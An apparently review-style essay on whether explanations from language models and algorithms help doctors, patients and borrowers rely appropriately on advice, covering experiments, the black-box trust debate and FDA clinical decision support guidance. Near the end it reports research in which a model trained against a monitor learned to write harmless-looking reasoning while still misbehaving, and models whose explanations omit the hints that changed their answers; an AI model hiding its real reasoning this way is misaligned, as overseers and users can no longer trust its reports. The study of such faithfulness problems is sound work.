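Written explanations had the best overall results because the classifier was right five times as often as it was wrong. If the effects stayed the same for a worse classifier, people would do better without its help once its accuracy fell below about 61%. The overall differences between the four kinds of help weren't statistically significant, but when the prediction was wrong, a written explanation did significantly more harm than the prediction alone.

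Three dermatologists had rated the explanations, and lay people readily followed the written ones even when the dermatologists thought they were poor. Zewe adds in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that non-experts found vague or generic explanations more convincing. GPT-4V rarely invented a clinical sign. In one case, the classifier had labelled an unusual but benign mole a melanoma, and GPT-4V wrote that one half of the mole didn't match the other. Asymmetry is a real warning sign for melanoma, but many odd-looking moles are also asymmetrical, so a lay reader would have had trouble seeing what was wrong with the explanation.

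In the second experiment, 153 primary care physicians had a much harder task because they had to name the disease in a photograph without a list of options. Alone, they put the right disease first in 11.5% of cases. A classifier that was right about 79% of the time raised this by 21.5 percentage points. This time the prediction without an explanation helped most (about 26 points) and the written explanation helped least (about 18), though the difference could easily be due to chance. Wrong predictions hardly affected the physicians' accuracy, whatever explanation came with them.

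The researchers describe the physicians as resilient. In Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, Xu explains the difference by saying that an expert can check an explanation against existing knowledge, while for a novice "the explanation itself may become part of the evidence that convinces them". This is plausible, but the accuracy figures only weakly support it. Physicians who are right 11.5% of the time have very few correct answers that a wrong suggestion could change. A physician who switched from one wrong diagnosis to the classifier's wrong diagnosis would have relied on it badly, but the accuracy score would stay the same.

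A comparison with 320 medical students on the same task is more informative, though its measure of deference has a related problem. The study calls participants deferential if they were right only on cases where the classifier was right, and students met this definition more often than physicians did. But someone who didn't know the answers to the cases the classifier got wrong would also count as deferential, even if they hadn't followed it.

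*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence that training protects readers from wrong estimates, because its experienced readers were accurate enough with right estimates for a drop to show. Twenty radiology residents read written reports of 15 invented breast-imaging cases. Each report came with an estimated risk of cancer and a short interpretation, which were deliberately wrong half the time. Advanced residents chose the right management in 90.7% of cases with a right estimate and 89.3% with a wrong one, compared with 77.3% and 45.3% for early-stage residents. In cancer cases, the early-stage group's correct decisions fell from 23 out of 25 (92%) to 12 out of 25 (48%) when the estimate was falsely reassuring.

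The study was small and had no group that worked unaided, so part of the gap may reflect help from the right estimates rather than harm from the wrong ones. It also tested a number with a line of interpretation, not a reasoned explanation. Still, the junior doctor with the chest-pain patient is more like the early-stage residents than the advanced ones. Training in how AI works is not a reliable substitute for clinical experience either. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews a trial in which physicians with such training were still misled by wrong advice.

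### What helped radiologists

*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest case for written explanations. In the experiment, 101 US radiologists each diagnosed 20 real cases from short descriptions and scans. A control group worked without a model. The others saw one of three outputs from GPT-4: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with a short justification for each, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

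Radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning were more accurate than the control group (by 12.2 points), those who saw the plain diagnosis (by 7.2) and those who saw the list (by 9.7). When the diagnosis and its explanation were both wrong, radiologists followed 80.0% of the diagnoses at the top of a list, 30.6% of the plain ones and 30.4% of those with step-by-step reasoning. The researchers conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists spot GPT-4's errors, but these figures support that only in comparison with the list. The reasoning was no better at helping them reject a wrong diagnosis than the plain version, which had almost no explanation.

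GPT-4 was also more accurate when asked to reason step by step, getting 80% of the cases right, compared with 75% for the plain diagnosis and 65% for the first item on the list. A statistical adjustment for this difference in accuracy still favoured the step-by-step format. But when the team kept only the cases in which all three outputs were right or all three were wrong, the format no longer made a significant difference, though they point out that this removes the cases where the format could matter most. All of the study's evidence about wrong step-by-step advice comes from four cases, because there were only 20 cases and GPT-4 got 80% of them right in that format.

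When the diagnosis was right but the step-by-step explanation contained errors, the radiologists still followed the diagnosis 94.0% of the time, so they weren't rejecting advice merely because its reasoning was flawed. In the example the paper prints, the steps come after the diagnosis, so they are a rationale written after the fact. The radiologists rated all the formats about equally helpful, so a satisfaction survey would not have revealed the differences in accuracy.

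Spitzer and colleagues' results don't necessarily contradict the skin study, where doctors gained least from written explanations. In the skin study, GPT-4V justified whatever label the classifier produced, and the primary care physicians were mostly working outside their specialty. In Spitzer and colleagues' study, GPT-4 explained its own diagnoses to radiologists, who were working within theirs.

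### Consultations and conversations

Some apparent overreliance is coincidence, because doctors and models make the same mistakes on hard cases. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) measured how much of it is coincidence. Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. In 140 of them, an assistant built on GPT-4o listened and displayed possible diagnoses with brief rationales. In the other 120, it produced suggestions that the doctors never saw.

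Doctors included the right diagnosis among their top three in 74.6% of consultations with the assistant and 62.3% without it. When the assistant's main suggestion was wrong, doctors who saw it made the same mistake in 56.9% of cases, compared with 40.4% for doctors who hadn't seen it. The adjusted difference was 17 points, with a 95% interval from −2.7 to 36.8, so the trial neither establishes overreliance nor rules out a large amount of it.

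The assistant seemed to help only in the harder half of cases. Doctors did about 44 points better with it in the hardest quarter and 31 points better in the next, but about 8 points worse in the easiest quarter. The researchers are right to treat this result as exploratory, because they defined an easy case as one that unassisted doctors had got right. At least one author is affiliated with the assistant's manufacturer. The study compared using the whole assistant with using no assistant, so it can't isolate the effect of the rationales.

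*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (Tao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found no sign that specialists in real clinics copied a chatbot. The randomised trial covered 2,069 patients and 111 specialists at two hospitals in western China. The chatbot interviewed patients before they saw a specialist and wrote a report with a preliminary diagnosis and suggested tests, which specialists read for about 15 seconds. The researchers tried to tell from the specialists' notes which patients had used the chatbot, and did little better than chance.

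This is useful contrary evidence because it comes from working doctors with real patients, but it has limits. Where specialists had filled in the relevant part of their notes, the chatbot's report rarely disagreed with it. If a chatbot mostly proposes what the doctor would have written anyway, researchers can't tell whether the doctor copied it or reached the same conclusion independently. To find overreliance, they would have to identify the reports that were wrong and check what happened to those patients.

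People can also fail to use good advice. Sánchez describes a trial in which doctors scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning with access to GPT-4 and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, by Bean, Payne and colleagues, found a wider gap among the public. Its 1,298 UK participants received invented medical scenarios and either one of three language models or a free choice of other sources. When the models were given the full scenario, they named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, and the group without the models did better than the group with them.

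Part of the loss occurred because people described their symptoms incompletely. But a relevant condition came up in roughly two-thirds of conversations or more, and many people then left it out of their answer. The models mentioned about two conditions per conversation, of which a third were correct, and people's final lists were only slightly more accurate than that because they could not tell which suggestions were correct. The models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+) are now old, and newer ones may ask better questions, but that alone would not make people better at choosing between the suggestions.

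### Judging first

One possible remedy is to have people commit to an answer before they see the system's. The skin study tested this within each group. Half the participants decided alone and then again with the classifier's help. The other half decided with its help first, then reconsidered after its output had disappeared from the screen.

Seeing the classifier first raised the share of deferential lay people by an average of 8.4 points, but the rise wasn't statistically significant. Among physicians, the largest rise was 19 points, for those given written explanations. With 153 physicians across eight experimental conditions, that is about four people. Final accuracy was no different in either experiment. The researchers recommend that clinicians judge first, and Zewe reports a further suggestion that the system should then point out conditions the user hasn't considered. This design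 is a sensible precaution, but the evidence here doesn't prove that it works.

In the loan experiment, people relied too much on the model even though everyone made their own judgement first. Users of the GPT-4 agent abandoned nearly nine in ten of their right answers when the model contradicted them. Another chatbot, built by He and colleagues, steered people back to the three features they had named as most important in their first decision. Its users kept 26% of their contradicted right answers, only slightly more than the 23% kept by users of the ordinary scripted chatbot.

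Judging first may also make doctors less open to correct advice. Spitzer and colleagues cite research in which diagnostic suggestions improved doctors' accuracy when they came before the doctor had formed a hypothesis, but made little difference afterwards. A doctor who has already settled on reflux, for example, may give too little weight to a correct warning about the heart. The best order probably depends on whether the doctor or the system is more likely to be wrong, which nobody in the emergency department knows in advance. Judging first does provide a record of the doctor's own opinion, so the hospital can later see when the advice changed it.

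### Credit and pensions

The UK's financial regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority, tested whether explanations help people challenge a bad credit decision. Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues (2025), in *Credit where credit is due*, asked 8,860 UK adults to imagine themselves as each of five loan applicants and accept or challenge an algorithm's decision. Two decisions were correct. The other three wrongly refused the loan: one used incorrect data about the applicant, one relied too heavily on a single fact, and one ignored relevant facts such as an income of £280,000.

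The control group saw an overview of all the data available to the algorithm. A second group saw which features the algorithm had used, how important each was and whether it helped or hurt. A third saw both, and a fourth saw both plus the exact rule behind the decision. The table gives the control group's results and the other groups' differences from them in percentage points.

| | Data overview | Features used | Combination | Combination and rule |
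|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements overall | 82% | −3 | −4 | −7 |
| Caught incorrect data | 92% | +2 | +2 | 0 |
| Caught reliance on one fact | 77% | −6 | −6 | −18 |
| Caught ignored facts | 51% | −11 | −15 | −20 |
| Confident they could challenge a decision | 72% | +6 | +4 | +4 |

More detail about the algorithm made people more confident and, on average, worse at judging it. Belton and colleagues offer two possible reasons. The extra information may make the error harder to notice, or an explanation of the rule may lead people to check whether the algorithm followed the rule instead of whether the rule makes sense. The pattern fits the second reason better, because the added detail made people's judgement much worse when the error was in the rule but not when it was in the data.

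The explanations weren't written by a language model, and the algorithm was much simpler than a lender's. Every group received an explanation, so the experiment can't show whether giving one is worse than giving none. But a lender that uses a language model to narrate accurate attributions will produce something very like the second group's explanation, in better prose. The man who was refused $12,000 might confirm that every figure in such a letter is true and never ask why a few recent applications should count for so much.

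In *Do People Follow AI Advice?*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) measured how much advice changed people's pension choices, since these have no single right answer. They had 400 South Korean employees divide a hypothetical pension among 11 products, with a bonus that depended on performance. Each person then saw either a risky portfolio from GPT-4 Turbo or a cautious one from GPT-4o, based on the same information, and could revise their choice. Half also read a short rationale.

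About 37% of the difference between the two recommendations carried over into people's final portfolios. Four in five people revised their choice, nearly always towards the advice, and moved about halfway to it on average. In this experiment, the recommendation changed people's choices, but the rationale had no detectable effect. How much risk people took with their pension therefore depended partly on which model advised them, though their return relative to risk didn't detectably change.

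Clients may not notice when advice is bad. *Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors? (2025)* compared a language-model adviser that considered the investor's preferences with one that didn't. The personalised adviser led to better decisions, but it steered people towards the wrong assets when it misunderstood their preferences. Participants couldn't tell the two advisers apart. There seem to be no comparable experiments on working loan officers. The professionals who rated LEXMA's explanations chose the ones they preferred, but nobody measured whether the explanations helped them catch a bad decision.

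### Explanations that readers can check

Explanations sometimes increase acceptance of right answers without increasing acceptance of wrong ones. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making (2026)* tested people on questions from the LSAT, the US law-school entrance exam, with an AI system that was right 60% of the time. When people saw only the system's prediction, they agreed with 62.5% of its right answers and corrected 27.5% of its wrong ones. With explanations from a language model, these figures rose to 89.2% and 47.5%. People relied on the system more appropriately, but they still failed to correct more than half of its errors.

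The likely reason is that an LSAT question contains everything needed to answer it, so a reader can check the explanation's argument against the passage. A lay person can't check a claim about a mole's border this way, nor can a borrower check a scoring model he has never seen. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models (2025)* reports results consistent with this. Explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. Sources, and contradictions that readers noticed within an explanation, gave them something to check and reduced their reliance on wrong answers.

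Making people warier of language models' advice is less useful than helping them tell good advice from bad. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations (2026)* cites a comparison of several interventions that reduced overreliance on the models' advice without improving appropriate reliance. People who reject more advice overall will also reject more of the wrong advice, even if they are no better at spotting it.

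### Wrong answers and unfaithful explanations

Nearly all of these experiments vary whether the answer is right, and very few vary whether the explanation is faithful. Results about correctness don't carry over to faithfulness. In the skin study, GPT-4V was separate from the classifier whose predictions it explained, so the explanations' faithfulness was doubtful whether the prediction was right or wrong. The gap between +13.4 and −21.1 points is therefore the effect of persuasive support for wrong answers. *Critical or Compliant? (2025)* varies the explanation by inserting reasoning errors and changing its tone, but an explanation with wrong reasoning may still be faithful.

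Unusually, the researchers in the credit experiment built the algorithm and knew exactly how it decided. Their explanations of its features and rule were faithful, but made people worse at catching its faults. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* cites one study that compared unfaithful explanations with genuine ones. Users who saw them one at a time rated both kinds as equally trustworthy, but these ratings are little evidence of how people would have acted.

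A direct experiment would keep the model's answer the same and vary only what the explanation disclosed. For example, all the doctors could receive the same recommendation to discharge the woman with chest pain. Half would read an explanation citing the meal and the normal tests. The other half would also read that the model had recommended admission until someone typed "I think this is reflux". If the second group ordered more repeat troponin tests, mainly for patients who needed them, the disclosure would have helped doctors judge when to rely on the model.

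## Whether reliance requires a faithful explanation

If a model's recommendations usually turn out right, a doctor could fairly ask why its reasons matter at all. One argument that they do matter has four premises:

1. Relying on a recommendation in a serious case requires grounds for thinking it right in that case.
2. A track record gives grounds about a class of cases.
3. An explanation adds grounds about the case at hand only if the reader can check its content without the model, or if it truthfully reports how the model reached its answer.
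4. Nobody has shown that self-explanations generally report that process truthfully.

If all four hold, a doctor who reads a self-explanation learns about her patient only from the parts she can check herself. Whether she may still follow the recommendation depends on how far the model's track record can substitute for reasons. Holm (2023), in *On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine*, distinguishes two positions on this: the Validation View, on which proper testing is enough, and the Explanation View, on which the doctor must also be able to understand why the system produced its output.

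### From a class of patients to one patient

Suppose a model gives the right advice for 900 of 1,000 patients with chest pain. A doctor who knows nothing else should be 90% confident in its advice about the next patient, so a track record is relevant to a single case. But she usually knows more. Suppose 100 of those patients had diabetes and arrived within three hours of their first symptoms, and the model was right about only 60 of them. For a woman with diabetes who arrives two hours after her first symptoms, 60% is the better estimate. That estimate might change again if someone had separately counted the cases in which a doctor typed in a guess.

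As the class is narrowed, it fits her better but contains fewer tested cases, and eventually none. The difference between class and case is therefore a matter of degree, and a guideline on repeating troponin tests also rests on studies of groups. The second premise is right that an average can hide the group that matters. A truthful explanation would help here, because if it showed that the model had followed the doctor's guess, she would know that the model's average score was the wrong number to go by.

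### Treatments that work for unknown reasons

The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that doctors often rely on treatments that have a good track record but no known explanation. They prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without understanding how it worked, and had used lithium to stabilise mood for half a century while its mechanism remained uncertain. Relying on theory has sometimes harmed patients. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed removing more tissue would make breast cancer less likely to return, until clinical trials showed that the theory was false. London concludes that a blanket preference for simpler, less accurate models would harm patients.

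Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, argue for computational reliabilism, the view that people are justified in believing a system's results if a reliable process produced them, even if nobody can follow the process. On this view, hospital staff can justifiably trust a chemotherapy dose because the program that calculated it is reliable. Evidence of reliability comes from checking results against known solutions and experimental data, testing whether they depend on quirks of the model, reviewing how earlier systems performed, and consulting experts.

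Under both arguments, a good enough record can supply grounds in the particular case, so neither refutes the demand for them. Durán and Jongsma add that justified belief still doesn't settle what to do. If a reliable algorithm detects a raised risk of sepsis in a premature baby, some doctors will give antibiotics at once to be safe, while others, also to be safe, will wait for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects.

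Language models may not have the kind of record these arguments need. London would restrict each system to specific tasks on which researchers have tested it, preferably in prospective trials against standard care. A general chatbot has no equivalent of a drug's approved use, since a doctor can ask it about anything.

Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021), in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, point out another difference: aspirin's mechanism stays the same, while many algorithms change as they receive new data. The world changes too. In their example, an algorithm correctly learns that patients from one ZIP code have more severe cancers because of a toxic factory. If the factory closes five years later, the algorithm may then overrate how serious cancers from that area are, and patients may have unnecessary surgery. (They also catch Durán and Jongsma in an apparent contradiction,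 because the paper that says trust doesn't require transparency later calls transparency necessary for it.)

Unlike aspirin, a language model's recommendation comes with an explanation, which can change what the doctor does. A trial of the recommendations alone would therefore leave out part of the intervention.

### Validating outcomes instead

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, argue that current explanation methods are unlikely to deliver trust, transparency or less bias in decisions about individual patients. They instead call for rigorous validation across diverse populations, with evidence that patients do better and that marginalised groups are not disadvantaged.

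Babic, Gerke and colleagues made a similar case in "Beware explanations from AI in health care" (*Science*, 2021). They criticize the usual kind of explanation software, in which a second, simpler algorithm imitates an opaque one. The reasons it gives may not be the real ones, so users get what they call "ersatz understanding". Changing a few pixels in a scan can also produce a quite different explanation. Physicians trust approved drugs without having read the trials, and Babic and colleagues think physicians could trust medical AI in the same way, provided that regulators examine how it performs when its intended users operate it.

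That proviso matters because, by the paper's own account, most AI medical devices in the US had reached the market by showing that they were equivalent to an existing device, usually without a clinical trial. People who prefer validation to explanation therefore often appeal to evidence that nobody has collected.

Babic and colleagues also suggest letting users change the inputs and see how the output changes, which may be their most useful idea for language models. The emergency doctor can delete "I think this is reflux" and ask again several times. This gives her some evidence of whether her guess affected the recommendation for this patient, without her having to trust the model's explanation.

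Holm thinks validation is not enough when doctor and patient decide together. In his example, taken from Bjerring and Busch, an opaque system recommends removing both of a patient's breasts. She asks why this is better than the alternatives, and "the system is very accurate" is a poor answer. Much of what she needs is ordinary medical evidence, which her doctor could find elsewhere. But the system's ranking of the options may also depend on a value judgement, for example that a longer life is worth more pain. A patient who would choose comfort over extra months needs to know about that judgement, and she can't learn it from a textbook. Véliz and colleagues note that neither she nor her doctor can learn it from an opaque system.

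### Letting inspectable models decide

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues that decisions should be made with models people can read, such as a short list of rules, instead of opaque models with or without explanations. A readable model is its own explanation. Rudin argues that any separate explanation of an opaque model must be wrong somewhere, because a perfect one would make the original model unnecessary.

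Holm mentions a reply to this, which is that the ideal gas law is also inaccurate in places but still explains how gases behave. That is a fair point, but only a partial answer, because physicists know roughly where the gas law fails, while a doctor reading a model's rationale has no similar knowledge of where it fails.

Rudin rejects the usual objection that inspectable models are less accurate, at least for structured data with meaningful features. When she worked on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, the performance of competing algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Reading the models let her team find faults in the data, and correcting those faults improved the predictions far more than switching algorithms would have. She also cites COMPAS, a proprietary system that US courts use to estimate whether someone will be arrested again. It uses more than 130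 inputs but predicts no better than three rules about age and past crimes.

In a well-known case, a neural network rated pneumonia patients with asthma as less likely to die than other pneumonia patients. The rating was accurate because hospitals sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care. A hospital that used the ratings to decide who needed intensive care would have denied these patients the treatment that lowered their risk. Rich Caruana and colleagues preferred a less accurate model in which they could see the effect of asthma and correct it. London replies that the network was a good predictor of deaths under existing care, and that the mistake would be using it for something else. He's right, but someone has to notice that the prediction doesn't fit the use, and that is easier with a model people can read.

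Rudin's proposal suits lending well because loan files are the kind of structured data she has in mind. An inspectable model could score the application, with a language model used at most to put the result into words. The proposal is much less helpful to a doctor who has typed a paragraph about a patient. Babic and colleagues accept simple models where they perform as well, but expect them to be less accurate on images and genetic sequences. The philosopher Grote favours inspectable design for medical machine learning in general, but nobody has an inspectable model that answers free-text clinical questions as well as a language model does. Barez and colleagues report that language models with sparser, more readable internals perform worse, and would have to be impractically large to match ordinary ones.

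### Guidelines and loan scores

An explanation of free-text advice can be useful even if it is unfaithful. Suppose the model had cited a guideline that recommends repeating the troponin test when the first one was done soon after the pain began. The doctor could look it up, confirm the wording and decide whether it fits her patient, even if the guideline had not influenced the model. She would then be relying on the guideline, and the model would have saved her a search.

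A refused borrower might read the explanation "your recent credit applications tipped the decision". He can confirm that he made the applications, but not that they changed the outcome. That is a claim about the lender's system, and only someone who can rerun his file can test it.

Many explanations combine a fact about the case with a claim about how the model reached its decision. "I recommend discharge because the troponin was normal" contains a test result, which the doctor can check, and a claim that this result led the model to its recommendation, which she can't. After confirming the result, she can easily feel that she has confirmed the whole sentence.

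Checking each fact also won't reveal what an explanation leaves out. Every fact cited for sending the woman home was true. Herrewijnen and colleagues propose treating self-explanations as arguments for a person to evaluate, with the model setting out the evidence for and against each possible diagnosis and the doctor deciding. Asking for evidence against a diagnosis should at least make omissions less likely. But the proposal is hard to reconcile with their claim that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation, because a doctor who has checked an argument's facts and reasoning can safely act on it even if it doesn't describe how the model reached its answer. Their claim does hold for statements whose truth depends on the model's process, like the one about the loan score.

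Barez and colleagues raise a different worry, that a model might copy a diagnosis from a similar case in its training data and justify it with textbook medicine. The doctor can verify the diagnosis, so this patient is not harmed. But copying from similar cases may produce a wrong diagnosis for another patient, and only a faithful explanation would reveal that the model does it.

An explanation could also add grounds for reliance in a third way, which the premise leaves out. Even if it were neither checkable nor truthful, it could serve as a warning sign if muddled explanations tended to accompany wrong answers. A lender could then send cases with muddled explanations to a human reviewer. The evidence for such a link is limited so far.

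The premise also overstates how much truthful reporting would settle. Suppose tests found that 90% of a model's explanations were truthful. A doctor reading one of them would again have only a track record to rely on, this time of the model's explanations. Rudin makes the same complaint about explanation software that agrees with the original model 90% of the time. Durán and Jongsma would add that the explanation comes from a process as opaque as the one it describes. In self-explanation, the same model produces both the decision and the explanation.

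The remaining premise is that nobody has shown self-explanations to be truthful in general. It is the least controversial of the four, provided it includes the words "in general". Models often fail to mention planted hints that changed their answers, though their explanations do help observers predict what they will do. Training could make explanations less truthful. Barez and colleagues describe work by Baker and colleagues in which developers rewarded a model for reasoning that looked acceptable to a monitor, and the model learned to write harmless-looking reasoning while still misbehaving. A developer could still have good evidence that one system's explanations are truthful on one kind of task, and the premise would not apply in that case.

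### People misreport their reasons too

In 1977, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reviewed experiments in which people were wrong about what had influenced them. In one, shoppers asked to pick the best of four identical pairs of stockings, laid out in a row, strongly favoured the pair on the far right. None of them gave its position as a reason, and when asked, nearly all denied that position had affected their choice. Nisbett and Wilson also found that people's explanations of their own behaviour resembled outsiders' guesses, as if both were working out a likely reason rather than observing the real one. This is uncomfortably similar to the finding that one language model can explain another's answer almost as usefully as the model that gave it.

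If hospitals accept doctors' reasons on these terms, it may seem unfair to demand more of a model. London notes that most human decisions are no more open to inspection than a neural network's. Barez and colleagues give three reasons to demand more. First, documents and professional licensing let others cross-examine people in critical jobs. Second, developers can train a model, even by accident, in a way that separates what it thinks from what it says, and people don't normally undergo such training. Third, it is acceptable to examine a model's internals but not to scan a doctor's brain.

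The reply about training seems the best of these. Hospitals can check a model's answers against documents too. Barez and colleagues concede elsewhere that current tools for examining models' internals don't scale to the largest models.

A more important difference is that one model may handle millions of cases. Suppose an unstated factor wrongly changes one recommendation in 500. A doctor who sees 2,000 patients a year makes four such mistakes, and the doctor down the corridor probably makes different ones. A model that answers 10 million questions makes 20,000, and they may all go the same way for the same sort of patient. A patient who seeks a second opinion may get it from the same model. (Doctors trained alike share biases too, so they aren't fully independent either.)

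The scale at which a model is used also makes it easier to test. A hospital could show a model the same patient's case fifty times in an afternoon with one sentence changed, whereas a doctor would remember the earlier visits. A hidden influence in a widely used model does more damage than one in a single doctor's judgment and is easier to find, so the case for holding models to a stricter standard doesn't depend on people being honest about their own reasons.

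People also commit themselves when they give reasons. A loan officer who refuses one applicant for having too many recent credit applications will look arbitrary if she approves another with just as many, and a colleague can tell her so. Giving a reason in one conversation doesn't commit a language model to applying it in the next.

### True reasons for an accurate refusal

Suppose the lender's estimate for the man who wanted $12,000 was exactly right, and 17 of every 100 applicants like him would default. The lender then has good grounds to refuse him, but it may still owe him the true reasons for its decision.

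Accuracy mostly benefits the patient in medicine, so a good track record can largely replace an explanation, but in lending it benefits the lender. Of 100 applicants like this man, 83 would have repaid, and each of them is refused under a policy that benefits someone else. Telling them how well the policy works doesn't answer their complaint. Babic and colleagues recognise a similar problem in medicine when a system decides which patients get a limited number of dialysis machines. They would want an inspectable model with rules set in advance, even if it were less accurate, because the patients have a claim to a fair procedure.

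A loan applicant who is given the true reasons for a decision can correct a wrong entry in his file, object that a factor shouldn't count, or work out what to change. If the reasons are false, he may end up fixing things that weren't the problem. A lender that knowingly gives false reasons deceives him, and one that lets a language model write whatever sounds right is careless about whether it deceives him.

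An explanation can also match a system's decisions closely and still be false. Rudin imagines software that imitates a system for predicting arrests and produces the explanation "this person is predicted to be arrested because they are black". Because age and criminal history are correlated with race in the data, a rule based on race could reproduce the predictions fairly well even if the system never used race. That explanation would not help a defendant who wanted to know what had counted against him.

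Lenders can object that full disclosure would help applicants game the score, and Rudin acknowledges that companies profit from keeping their models secret. These are reasons to withhold exact weights, but they don't justify giving a wrong reason or omitting an important one. The British credit experiment suggests that applicants sometimes make poor use of explanations. Even if the man would do the same, part of his claim is that he shouldn't be misled, and the letter misled him by leaving out his recent credit applications.

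## Medical rules that rest on human review

In the US, the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some medical software from regulation as a medical device on the ground that a doctor can check the basis for its recommendations. Without the exemption, the maker may have to show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that the software is safe and effective before selling it. *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the FDA's nonbinding guidance for developers, explains how the agency interprets the law and which products it intends to regulate.

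Software that supports clinical decisions is exempt if it meets all four of these criteria:

1. It doesn't acquire, process or analyse a medical image, or a signal or pattern from a test or sensor.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, either about the patient or from sources such as clinical guidelines.
3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
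4. It lets that professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that she doesn't rely primarily on them when deciding about a patient.

The criteria depend on what the software is intended to do, but a language model can easily do something else. In *Large language model non-compliance with FDA guidance for clinical decision support devices*, Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter (2024) instructed two popular models to stay within the FDA's limits, but both readily produced the kind of advice that only a regulated device should give.

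The limits on inputs can also produce odd results. A doctor may type in a single troponin result or the text of an electrocardiogram report, since both count as medical information. But software that reads the electrocardiogram's trace is a device, and so is software that estimates the size of a heart attack from troponin readings over 24 hours, because the FDA treats the series as a pattern. The woman with chest pain needed a repeat troponin test, and it's unclear how many results a tool could compare before it became a device.

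### What changed in January 2026

The FDA revised its 2022 guidance on 6 January 2026 and replaced the new version on 29 January, after finding references to time-critical decisions that should have been removed. Its commissioner at the time, Marty Makary, presented the revision as a way to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation". The law firm Covington sees no fundamental shift, and the text supports that view on most points.

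The main change concerns software that gives one recommendation instead of a list. Under the 2022 version, such software generally counted as a device. The FDA now says it will not enforce the device requirements if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. This policy, known as enforcement discretion, leaves the FDA's interpretation of the law unchanged. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* therefore overstates the change when it describes such software as exempt.

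This matters for language models, which often give a single answer with arguments for it. The old preference for lists was also a weak safeguard. In Spitzer and colleagues' experiment, radiologists followed wrong diagnoses much more often when GPT-4 put them at the top of a list than when it gave a single diagnosis. But the guidance doesn't define "clinically appropriate". The model that recommended discharge for the woman with chest pain mentioned no alternative, although keeping her for a second test was the better option.

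The FDA still classifies time-critical software as a device, but its stated reason has changed. In 2022 it held that such software's output didn't count as "recommendations". It now argues that urgency leaves doctors no time to review the basis for a recommendation and increases automation bias. The FDA won't regulate a program that predicts a patient's risk of future cardiovascular events from a few ordinary measurements, but it will regulate one that predicts the risk for the next 24 hours. It doesn't specify a cutoff between the two. Ranji, in *Analyzing This Week's Federal Healthcare AI Announcements*, notes that the software it won't regulate includes tools that recommend antibiotics or intravenous fluids, which hospital patients can need urgently.

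To meet the independent-review criterion, the FDA recommends that developers disclose:

- the software's purpose, its intended users and the patients it is for
- the inputs it needs, why they are relevant and how good the data must be
- in plain language, how the developer built and validated the algorithm, with what data and with what results
- for each patient, the relevant facts and anything missing or unexpected in the record

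Developers may use other methods if these also let a professional review the basis for a recommendation. The FDA warns against giving doctors too much detail and suggests that some developers test whether users can work with the information. It doesn't ask developers to test whether the stated reasons for a recommendation are the ones that produced it.

### What counts as the basis

Software built to handle the chest-pain case would be a device no matter how well it explained its recommendations. The FDA gives an almost identical example, a program that uses electrocardiogram reports and cardiac blood tests to identify patients who may be having a heart attack. But a model could give the same kind of explanation for a decision that isn't urgent. Whether that explanation met the criterion would depend on whether "basis" means the medical evidence for the recommendation or the factors that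 influenced the model's recommendation.

| Explanation for sending the woman home | Basis as medical evidence | Basis as what moved the model |
|---|---|---|
| Cites the meal and the normal tests, when the doctor's guess decided the answer | Reviewable | Not reviewable |
| "Because you think this is reflux", when that is true | Nothing medical to review | Disclosed |
| "Low risk", with no reasons | Not reviewable | Not reviewable |

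An unfaithful but checkable explanation therefore satisfies the first reading but not the second. It can satisfy the first even if it is medically unsound, because the criterion is meant to let the doctor find the flaw and reject the advice.

The FDA's text gives some support to both readings. Its example of good practice is a program that lists treatments for kidney failure from a practice guideline and shows how the patient's data match the guideline's criteria. In such a program, the guideline is both the evidence for the recommendation and the cause of it, so there is no need to choose between the readings. With a language model, the evidence given for a recommendation can differ from what caused it.

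The FDA mostly asks for evidence, such as guidelines, studies and validation results. But it also describes a program that suggests follow-up after a mammogram and fails the criterion, partly because doctors get no information about "the key variables that influenced the recommendations". Here the FDA is asking what caused the recommendation, which a list of inputs wouldn't show. The emergency doctor knows that her guess was an input, because she typed it, but she doesn't know that it decided the answer.

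Shiyi Xu (2026), in *From “assistant” to “autonomous”*, argues that language models fail the independent-review criterion altogether. Xu says the real basis for a recommendation is a set of token probabilities that no clinician can inspect, and that a rationale written afterwards is just more output. This argument works only if "basis" means what caused the model's recommendation. Xu also objects that a citation may be invented, or may be real but not support the claim, and that a single confident recommendation hides how uncertain the model was. These objections apply to either reading of "basis".

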